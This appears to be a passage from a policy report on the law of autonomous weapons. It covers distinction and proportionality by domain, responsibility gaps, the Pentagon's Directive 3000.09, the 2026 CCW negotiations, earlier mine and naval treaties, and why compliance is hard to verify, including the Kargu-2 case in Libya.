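Legal status is clearest on land, where navigation autonomy has advanced least. A ground robot has no flag, captain or right of passage, and the law treats it as equipment, like a truck or a rifle.

### One weapon in four places

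A hypothetical flying weapon searches an area for up to an hour and attacks the first ship or vehicle it identifies as military. Its software recognises every military target but also mistakes one in 100 civilian ships and vehicles for military ones. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes ships at 15 knots, a car at 60 kilometres an hour and a person walking.

| Place | Military targets | Civilian ships or vehicles | Share of matches that are civilian | How soon the nearest civilians could reach the target |
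|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-ocean | 1 | 0 | 0% | 7 hours (ship 200 km away) |
| Shipping lane | 1 | 50 | 33% | 11 minutes (ship 5 km away) |
| Front line | 20 | 5 | 0.25% | 2 minutes (car 2 km away) |
| Town | 5 | 2,000 | 80% | 7 seconds (person 10 m away) |

IHL sets no maximum error rate, but a commander could hardly defend the weapon under the rule of distinction in the town, or in the shipping lane, where a third of its matches would be civilian. The civilian share would be much lower over the front line, even though that is on land. But the front-line figure does not count members of the armed forces whom IHL protects, such as medics, the wounded and anyone surrendering. Software that recognises vehicles might attack a military ambulance, or a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

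Proportionality is harder to judge, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plan, which isn't in the weapon's data. A tank guarding the only bridge is worth more as a target than an identical one waiting for a new engine. This hardly matters in mid-ocean, where there is no civilian harm to weigh, but in a town the tank may be parked beside an apartment block, and the expected harm to residents has to be weighed against the value of destroying it.

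A commander can weigh these things before launch, but only if the judgement will still be valid when the weapon attacks. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long it might stay valid, which is longer than the weapon's one-hour search only in mid-ocean.

The precautions required in an attack depend partly on whether the weapon has a working link to its operator. If it does, a person can usually look at the target first, and an army would need a good reason to skip that check. Without a link, the check may not be feasible, but the attack must still satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality. The commander could compensate by making the search smaller and shorter. Over the front line, that might mean searching one field for a minute, just after a surveillance drone has filmed tanks there and no civilians nearby. Underwater, there is usually no link, but there are also few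 civilians.

*From technology to law* proposes that a drone boat that loses its operator should face the same time limit as a drifting contact mine. A 1907 convention requires such a mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. But a mine on a one-knot current drifts less than two kilometres in an hour, whereas a Corsair at top speed covers about 65, so a limit on distance would probably protect other ships better.

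### State, commander, operator or maker

States are in principle the easiest to hold responsible, because they answer for what their armed forces do. After the submarine USS *Greeneville* sank the *Ehime Maru* in 2001, the United States paid more than $20 million in compensation, and the Navy disciplined the captain. If an uncrewed submarine caused the same accident, the government could owe just as much, but there would be no captain aboard to discipline.

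Damages from collisions at sea are generally divided according to fault, so the lack of a proper lookout would count against a drone boat's owner. Investigators found this fault on the American research boat in the Lake Erie collision. On land, the US Foreign Claims Act lets the military compensate people abroad for accidents, but not for damage in combat.

Victims of wartime mistakes depend largely on politics for redress. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The United States prosecuted nobody, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

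Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But a machine can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't fit machines. The commander can still be guilty of launching an unlawful attack, but generally only if they acted with intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness.

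The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap. If nobody could predict or control what such a weapon did, punishing the programmer or the commander would be unfair, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) lists accountability among the concerns that American policy does not adequately address.

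One reply is that the responsibility gap already exists without autonomy. People made every important decision aboard the *Vincennes*, and no court punished any of them. This weakens the claim that autonomy creates the gap, but autonomy could still make such cases more common.

A better reply is that someone decided to launch the weapon and could have known its error rate. A commander who released the imagined weapon over the town could not plausibly call a civilian death unforeseeable. In mid-ocean there would be hardly anyone to harm by mistake. The gap in responsibility is widest in places like the front line, where each launch may be reasonable but mistakes will still happen. If an army launched 10,000 of the weapons there and each attacked one object it identified as a target, they would hit about 25 civilian vehicles, possibly without any commander having been reckless.

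Armed forces could narrow the gap in responsibility by naming an officer who answers for each launch. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as requiring "clear human responsibility", but neither phrase specifies who is responsible. In Just Security's example of a drone swarm searching for scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation would answer for an unlawful attack on a vehicle found later.

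Operators risk taking the blame for decisions they had no time to make. Someone supervising a Phalanx gun, for example, may have only seconds to stop it. Responsibility can also be unclear when a drone boat has a person aboard. A question raised in Lawfare is how far a remote commander would remain responsible if a civilian mariner on the boat could override the commander's orders. A civilian might not help the boat qualify as a warship, because Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a crew under military discipline.

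Military contractors have considerable protection from lawsuits in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter, the Supreme Court shielded them from many claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor met them and warned of any dangers it knew about. The rule may protect the maker of a gun better than the maker of software that learns from examples, because nobody can specify precisely how such software should respond to every scene.

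Makers may also be losing control over how armed forces use their products. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. If companies lose this control, there is less reason to blame them when a commander misuses their products.

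### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The US military's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The required judgement can concern when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each target.

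Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use can require a new senior review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

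The exemptions favour some domains and tasks over others. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as self-driving supply robots. It doesn't cover mines either, which benefits navies. Supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from the senior review if they target only objects. Phalanx qualifies when it fires at missiles, but a sentry gun that selected people would not.

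The White House memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on 3 September 2026, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews. Its passage making commanders accountable is about civil liberties and surveillance, not mistaken attacks.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to study the risk of friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an accident, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after any such accident. Foreign governments could withdraw that access without a court ruling.

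The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's June draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. These records could narrow the responsibility gap, because a commander could hardly call a mistake unforeseeable after the same weapon had made it repeatedly. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that tests the weapons.

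### Has the law delayed anything?

Nobody outside the government can be sure whether the American review has blocked a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular system. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely silent. Congress may know more, since the law requires annual reports on approvals until 2029 and notice of any waiver.

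Even a full list of rejected weapons could understate the effect of reviews, because a company that expects a slow review may avoid it by never proposing an autonomous weapon or by adding a button for an operator to press. But experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw the revised directive as permission to proceed.

The armistice that kept South Korea's sentry gun out of the Demilitarized Zone is the clearest legal barrier in the historical record, but it applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. The dispute over warship status doesn't seem to have delayed the use of drone boats much, since Ukraine has attacked Russian ships with them for years and the United States has now used them against Iran.

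Just Security reports that policy alone keeps the Altius drones semi-autonomous. Such a policy can restrict what a drone does, because the drone waits for an operator's decision. But the "semi-autonomous" label does not change how a drone flies if it only follows a target its pilot has marked.

Legal caution probably limits how armed forces use automatic target selection more than whether engineers develop it. Even that effect is hard to separate from technical limits, because the law is easiest to satisfy where there are few civilians and the targets are distinctive, and software works best in the same conditions. Either could explain why guns on warships fire automatically while weapons in towns need human approval. Buyers' requests for safeguards on South Korea's Super aEgis II are better evidence of caution, though the buyers may not have been thinking about the law.

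Legal differences do not explain why autonomous navigation has advanced unevenly. Armies have found a self-driving supply robot harder to build than a submarine that navigates alone, even though the robot's legal status is undisputed and the American directive on autonomous weapons requires no senior review for it.

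## Where rules on autonomous weapons will be hardest to agree

For more than ten years, states have argued in Geneva about whether the existing law of armed conflict is enough for weapons that select their own targets. On 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on such weapons. A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news site Jurist, the CCW's 128 member states will decide only after that whether to make it binding.

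According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the text on the screen at about 2 a.m. still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the result as a defeat, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Both have a point. The experts' previous mandate was only to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), so drafting the instrument itself is a larger task. But any member can still block its contents, its legal force or both.

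### Who wants what

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, records many of the main positions. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

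The American delegate wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies, with subgroups on particular legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. Klare (2026) reported that it had stayed away from a UN meeting on military AI in June. The American position still leaves more room than the Russian one for detailed rules, as long as they are not binding.

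China supported developing rules and asked for a mandate everyone could accept, but did not commit to a binding text. India warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye, a large drone exporter, accepted the experts' report in September but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the report should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Forty-two countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November 2026, but its figure includes states that were only open to a binding instrument.

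Many of these states accepted a weaker text than they wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded last-minute deletions and major changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that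 no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Without a text, nobody can tell what "involved" would require. A sailor who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic is involved in a military decision, and so is an operator who approves a single target. Both governments could therefore keep such a promise without changing any of their weapons.

### What the drafts cover

The experts' drafts don't distinguish between domains. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not mention air, sea or land. It calls for limits on what types of target a weapon may attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times, but gives no figures.

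The definition that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 is also the same for every domain. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without an operator stepping in, and with deadly results. The reference to death was a compromise. According to SIPRI, most states wanted to remove the word "lethal", but China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping it.

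The word "capable" matters more, because the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. A loitering munition that can run with or without human approval, like the Harop, would apparently meet the definition even if the army using it always had an operator approve each target. That would not make it illegal, since the drafts mainly prohibit weapons and uses that would break existing law, and add measures such as testing, training and human control.

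In den Bosch also explained that people planning an attack have chosen the target if they pick out a particular formation, because that is a specific group. If they give the weapon a class of targets and it selects which members to attack, the definition covers the weapon. The Pentagon draws a similar line, so the United States may find this part of a future text easy to accept.

The definition of an autonomous weapon system may be very broad. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. Any component capable of contributing might then be part of an autonomous weapon system. The components could also be in different domains, such as an aerial drone that finds a target and a drone boat that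 attacks it.

The main proposal for stricter rules sorts weapons by what they attack. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but an hour later it may be carrying schoolchildren, and the weapon might not detect the change. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between launch and impact.

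The domain matters when someone has to apply such general rules to an actual attack. At the March 2026 talks, UNIDIR presented a field manual with separate scenarios for air, land and sea, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A limit on area or duration that is generous in one scenario could be useless in another.

### Older agreements for a single domain

The November talks provide little direct evidence about which domain will be hardest to agree rules for, because Russia and the United States resisted binding rules in general. Earlier agreements are more informative because several applied to only one domain.

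The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines followed the Russo-Japanese War, whose drifting mines kept sinking fishing boats and coastal traders after it ended. China's delegation told the conference that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people. The convention requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless if it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. The convention also forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping.

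The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required moored mines to become harmless if they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Navies gave up little by accepting these rules, because a loose mine is as dangerous to the side that laid it as to the enemy. The rule protecting commercial shipping would have restricted navies much more, and it was correspondingly weak. It banned laying mines with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, and a navy could almost always name a second object. France and Germany rejected the article anyway, and Russia never joined the convention. In the Second World War, navies mined merchant shipping on an enormous scale.

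The convention's wording is also outdated. It covers "automatic contact mines", but navies later developed mines that react to magnetism or sound instead of contact. CAPTOR, for example, reacted to sound.

On land, states eventually went much further. After CCW members agreed in 1996 only to restrict anti-personnel mines, a group of governments and campaigners negotiated a treaty outside the CCW that banned them completely. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, and more than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did.

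The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses almost the same words. The similarity makes sense because a mine with a pressure fuse and a robot with a camera can both attack someone no human has chosen. It also means the proposal may meet the same resistance as the treaty.

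Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the land-mine ban. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, attributed the withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

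The great majority of members stayed, so the withdrawals don't show that the ban was worthless. But the states that left were the ones that had come to expect a land invasion. They no longer believed, as they had when they accepted the rule, that they could do without the weapon.

In den Bosch told Reuters that without agreement in the CCW, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons. The obvious model is the Ottawa landmine treaty. A breakaway treaty would probably have stronger terms and many members, but not the countries developing most of the weapons. In September, South Korea, India and South Africa warned against splitting the talks between forums, even though South Africa wants negotiations.

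The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union took a different approach, setting rules for how their navies behaved without limiting any weapon. Their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required commanders to follow the international collision rules, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and led to yearly meetings between the navies.

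The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on rules for preventing incidents at sea in 1972 because each was protecting its own sailors. That incentive is weaker if the vessel in danger is uncrewed. The agreement also did little about submerged submarines, beyond requiring surface ships to display signals when exercising with them.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a better precedent for rules on autonomous navigation than for rules on target selection. Two navies could agree on how far their drone boats should stay from crewed warships, or on a signal to show that a boat has no crew, without settling who may choose a target. They might reach such an agreement even if the CCW talks fail.

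### Weapons that armies already depend on

Small attack drones seem the least promising place for a new rule, for these reasons:

1. A rule on a weapon achieves little unless the states that use the weapon accept it.
2. A state gives up more by accepting a rule if its forces already depend on the weapon.
3. It gives up even more if an enemy would keep using the weapon.
4. Small attack drones are in daily use on both sides in Ukraine, and jamming gives both sides a reason to make them more autonomous.
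5. Rules will therefore be hardest to agree for small attack drones.

The withdrawals from the land-mine ban support the second and third premises, as do the arguments that governments make for autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists saving soldiers' lives, freeing up personnel and continuing to work when jamming cuts communications, all of which Ukraine needs.

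Support for voluntary promises has also fallen as military use has grown. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The drop is only limited evidence that growing use weakened support, because American policy changed between the summits for reasons that had little to do with drones in Ukraine.

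The problem with the argument is that armies depend on small drones, but not yet on ones that select their own targets. Even when a drone has terminal guidance, a pilot usually marks the target. A rule against machines selecting people would leave nearly all of these drones in service. Armies that accepted the rule in 2027 might have to change very little about how they fight.

Governments could still object to losing a future option. An army may be able to add target selection to its existing drones through a software update, and may want to keep that option in case its enemy does the same. The definition adds to this worry because it is based on what a drone can do. A drone could therefore fall under the rules as soon as it received the update, even if the army kept an operator in charge. So the argument probably holds, but it depends more on what governments expect future software to do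 than on how many drones they fly today.

The prediction would be wrong if Russia, Ukraine or another heavy user accepted specific limits on target selection by small drones before states agreed on similar limits for weapons that few use. A vague promise of "human control" wouldn't count as a specific limit, because armies could read it as permission for what they already do. It would also count against the argument if governments resisted limits equally strongly in the air, at sea and on land, since that would suggest they object to binding rules in general.

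### Weapons that endanger few civilians

Another argument points to the undersea domain:

1. Governments accept limits on useful weapons mainly under public pressure.
2. Public pressure grows when people can see that a weapon harms civilians.
3. Undersea weapons threaten few civilians, and hardly anyone sees them in use.
4. Governments will therefore feel little pressure to limit them, and rules will be hardest to agree there.

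The history of mines fits this quite well. Photographs of people who had lost legs helped build support for the land-mine ban, and the deaths of fishermen helped put naval mines on the agenda of the 1907 Hague Conference. No comparable campaign has formed against torpedoes or the CAPTOR mine.

But governments don't always need public pressure to agree on military rules. The Incidents at Sea agreement protected naval crews and was of little interest to anyone else. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union opened for signature the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Hardly any civilians were in danger, but neither side had much use for nuclear weapons there, and each preferred that the other not have them there.

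Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. If large numbers of uncrewed submarines could follow them for weeks, those governments might want limits on uncrewed submarines to protect their own missile submarines. They might equally decide that following the other side's submarines was too valuable to give up.

The small number of civilians at sea also makes some rules easier to accept. A navy could accept both of the ICRC's proposals and keep its anti-submarine mines with little change, because the mines don't target people as such and a military submarine is a military object by nature.

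A rule that required a person to approve each target would be far more restrictive, because a weapon deep underwater usually has no link to an operator. The December draft seems to have allowed for this. It asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" that they destroy or disable themselves, so a submerged weapon could comply by disabling itself on a timer.

Agreement is therefore unlikely to be hardest undersea for every kind of rule. Weak public pressure better explains why governments may never take up the subject than why they would refuse a rule once they did. If navies agreed on detailed undersea limits without any accident or campaign, the argument that agreement depends on public pressure would be wrong. It would also be wrong to blame weak public pressure if an autonomous mine sank a ferry, the public demanded a rule, and the naval powers still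 refused.

### Weapons that nobody has fielded yet

Armed ground robots that select their own targets may offer the best chance of a strict rule:

1. An army loses little by renouncing a weapon it doesn't have.
2. Before anyone has fielded a weapon, governments can't be sure whether they or their enemies would gain more from it.
3. Ground robots in combat still rely on people to choose their targets.
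4. A ban on ground robots that select people should therefore be easier to agree now than later.

In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The Seabed Treaty likewise dealt with a weapon that hardly anyone planned to use.

Conditions for agreeing rules are still fairly favourable on land. The US Army has no large ground-robot programme to defend, and Small Wars Journal reported that Ukrainian officials oppose letting ground robots decide whom to attack. Fewer military careers and companies depend on ground robots than on aerial drones.

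However, armies had other ways to do most of what a blinding laser could do, and the 1995 ban left them free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. They would have fewer substitutes for a robot that could hold a position through heavy jamming. Governments can also be more cautious about a ban when they are unsure who will benefit. Russia already sees large advantages in autonomous weapons, and India wants rules that don't impede research.

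Believing that a rival is ahead has a similar effect, because a government in that position will see a freeze as locking in its disadvantage. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reports that Pentagon officials had concluded the American combat drone programme was lagging behind China's. CCAs may therefore be hard to regulate even though neither country has used them widely.

The moment may also have passed on land. As early as 2010, DODAAM designed its South Korean sentry gun to fire at people by itself. The armed robots that Ukraine reportedly sent into battle near Lyman needed operators, but they already had motors, cameras, radios and weapons. To make such robots autonomous, an army would mainly have to add software, perhaps adapted from an aerial drone.

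Armies already field robotic vehicles, so it is too late to agree rules before those vehicles enter service. There may still be time to ban autonomous target selection before it is fielded, and such a ban would let armies keep their supply robots and even their remotely controlled guns. But that time could run out very quickly, because armies could add target selection to robots they already have.

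This prediction would fail if the 2027–2028 talks couldn't produce even a narrow ban on ground robots that select people as targets, while no army was yet using them. It would also look wrong if states agreed to such a ban only after the robots had become common and killed civilians, as happened with land mines.

The arguments about fielding and public pressure also lead to opposite predictions for uncrewed submarines that attack by themselves. States should find these submarines easy to limit if early action matters more, because nobody has yet fielded them in large numbers, but hard to limit if public pressure matters more. Negotiating limits on them would therefore test the two arguments better than another round of talks about autonomous weapons in general.

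### One rule or several

The CCW already contains rules that differ by domain. Its protocol on mines covers those on land, including on beaches, but excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Its protocol on incendiary weapons is stricter for weapons dropped from aircraft than for those fired from the ground, so an army can avoid the stricter rule by using artillery, which causes the same burns. Separate rules for autonomous weapons could create similar loopholes. If states banned ground robots from selecting people as targets but allowed aerial drones to do it, an army could use drones instead.

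Some weapons also operate in several domains. Ghost Shark can travel underwater and then launch aerial drones at a target on land. If each domain had its own rule, states would have to decide which one applied, and a government could argue for the weakest. A single rule about target selection would cover the whole attack.

It is hard to choose a single limit that makes sense in the air, at sea and on land. A rule that no weapon may search for a target for more than one hour, for example, would not affect Phalanx, which completes an engagement in about a minute. It would cut the current Harpy's search time from nine hours to one and ban mines like CAPTOR, which may wait for months. It would still allow a small drone to hunt for people in a town for 59 minutes.

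A limit on area has the same problem. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Paris. On land it could contain a whole city, but in mid-ocean it might not contain a single ship. States would probably have to leave the number out, as the December draft did, and each government would then decide for itself what "context-appropriate" control meant.

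Rules about the type of target adapt better, because they need no number. They still affect each domain differently:

| Possible rule | Small attack drones | Armed ground robots | Undersea weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selecting people as targets | Major limit, since armies often attack soldiers on foot | Major limit for the same reason | Almost no effect |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Rules out civilian trucks carrying ammunition | Rules out a house in use as a firing position | Rules out merchant ships carrying weapons |
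| Some way to deactivate the weapon | Possible by radio until jamming starts, then by timer | Possible by radio or cable until the link fails, then by timer | Usually needs a timer |

A single ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, applied equally in the air, at sea and on land, would therefore in practice mostly restrict air and land forces. Navies could accept it easily, so their support would be less surprising. A rule limiting targets to military objects would constrain navies more, because stopping an enemy's trade is one of their main tasks in a long war. The Hague Convention's weak article on commercial shipping suggests that they would oppose such a rule.

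The most workable approach seems to be to combine one general rule about who or what a machine may select as a target with separate technical limits on time, area and deactivation for each domain. The subgroups on technical issues that the United States has proposed could draft those limits. Naval officers could discuss mines there without first settling what a drone may do in a town.

Even this arrangement would give each state more opportunities to object. Under the consensus rule, a government could accept the general text and then block the technical limits for the one domain where it expected to use the weapons.

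## Where compliance will be hardest to verify

Governments accept limits on their weapons more readily if they can verify that their rivals keep to the same limits. Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, wanted it to reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies that standard to military AI.

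Some rules work without formal verification. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies gave up little by accepting those bans. A drone that can keep choosing targets through heavy jamming could be much more useful to them, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

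There is a simple argument that verification will fail:

1. A rule on autonomous weapons would limit what a weapon does without a person.
2. What a weapon does without a person depends on its software.
3. Outsiders can't see the software, and the weapon's owner can change it quickly.
4. Counting or photographing weapons therefore can't show whether a state is keeping the rule.

The first premise fits the drafts under discussion in the CCW, but states could instead regulate something more visible. Gubrud and Altmann note that inspectors could easily check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, since most have no room for a crew. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

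The second premise has exceptions. A Harpy with only a radar seeker can't target people, whatever software it runs, and a land mine with a pressure fuse has no software. But an FPV drone with terminal guidance already has a camera and a processor, which may be all the hardware it needs to choose a target.

The third premise is most convincing once the code exists. Gubrud and Altmann warned that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They also expected a useful autonomous weapon to need extensive testing during development, which a state would struggle to hide. The need for testing is less reassuring now, because a permitted test of terminal guidance may look just like a forbidden test of target selection.

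The conclusion is therefore right about most armed drones, though counting them still sets an upper limit on how many could be autonomous. A state with ten armed uncrewed submarines can have at most ten autonomous ones. Inspectors can also observe how armed forces use their weapons, infer human control from the communications link, and examine software or records.

### Counting: the treaty that left out navies

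The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, shows how well counting weapons can work. It set overall limits of 40,000 battle tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces, 13,600 combat aircraft and 4,000 attack helicopters. Inspectors visited military sites, sometimes after a challenge from another state, and watched armies destroy surplus weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). They could recognise a tank by sight, and armies could not quickly convert trucks into tanks.

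None of the treaty's five categories included ships. The Soviet Union was interested in naval talks, but the Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* urged Washington not to let Moscow make the treaty depend on them. Even land-based naval aircraft were covered only by a separate political declaration, which the *Letter of Transmittal* to the US Senate lists alongside the treaty.

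Leaving out navies also made weapons on land harder to count. According to a US government analysis, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union at first left out more than 6,000 weapons that belonged to its naval infantry, coastal defence forces and several other organisations, and still left out almost 5,500 after a correction. The weapons were the same kinds as the army's, but Moscow argued that they belonged to forces outside the treaty. Further binding commitments in 1991 settled the dispute.

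A treaty limited to land robots could have a similar gap. When a Ukrainian drone boat put an armed robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit, for example, a government might have called the robot naval equipment.

Two physically identical drones can run different software that lets only one select its own targets. Inspectors could count both correctly and still not know whether either was prohibited under a rule on autonomous targeting.

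### Observing: the Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government went on the offensive near Tripoli against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A report by the UN's panel of experts on Libya (United Nations, 2021) described drones hunting down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. One of the weapons it named was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and can operate manually or autonomously.

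The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. But it wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had attacked the retreating troops, without specifying which weapon hit whom. The Kargu-2 might also have had a link to an operator at the time, even though it could attack without one. The panel's account therefore does not establish that a machine had hunted people by itself for the first time, as some news outlets concluded.

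Turkish military sources gave a different account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya, but said the drones were autonomous only on the way to the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. The manufacturer, STM, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both had reasons to deny an autonomous attack, though marketing also gave STM a reason to exaggerate what the drone could do.

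A witness in Libya would have seen a quadcopter dive at a target whether or not a person was controlling it. In a news article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drone researcher Zak Kallenborn said, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to connect any one casualty to a drone.

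Wreckage wouldn't necessarily have shown whether the drone was operating autonomously. Parts and serial numbers can identify the manufacturer, and a surviving memory chip might contain software for selecting targets. Such software would prove that the drone had an autonomous mode, but not that anyone had switched it on. To establish that, investigators would need a log of the drone's last commands. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* similarly says that even a weapon's insides don't always reveal what it can do.

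The UN panel had more success tracing how weapons reached Libya, even though Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates didn't answer its questions or gave few details. Crews avoided unloading weapons during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the ports, or hid the cargo behind walls of shipping containers. The panel still reconstructed a January 2020 voyage by the cargo ship *Bana*. Its tracking signal disappeared for more than two and a half days, but a fuel receipt placed it in Tripoli. Three crew members later told Italian authorities that the ship had carried tanks and rocket launchers.

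Port records and witnesses can prove that a weapon arrived. But a sailor who watched a Kargu-2 being brought ashore could not have known whether a person or the weapon itself would choose its targets.

### Inferring human control from the link

Investigators might instead look for the drone's radio signals. If they detected live video until impact, an operator could have been controlling the drone or just watching software make the choice.

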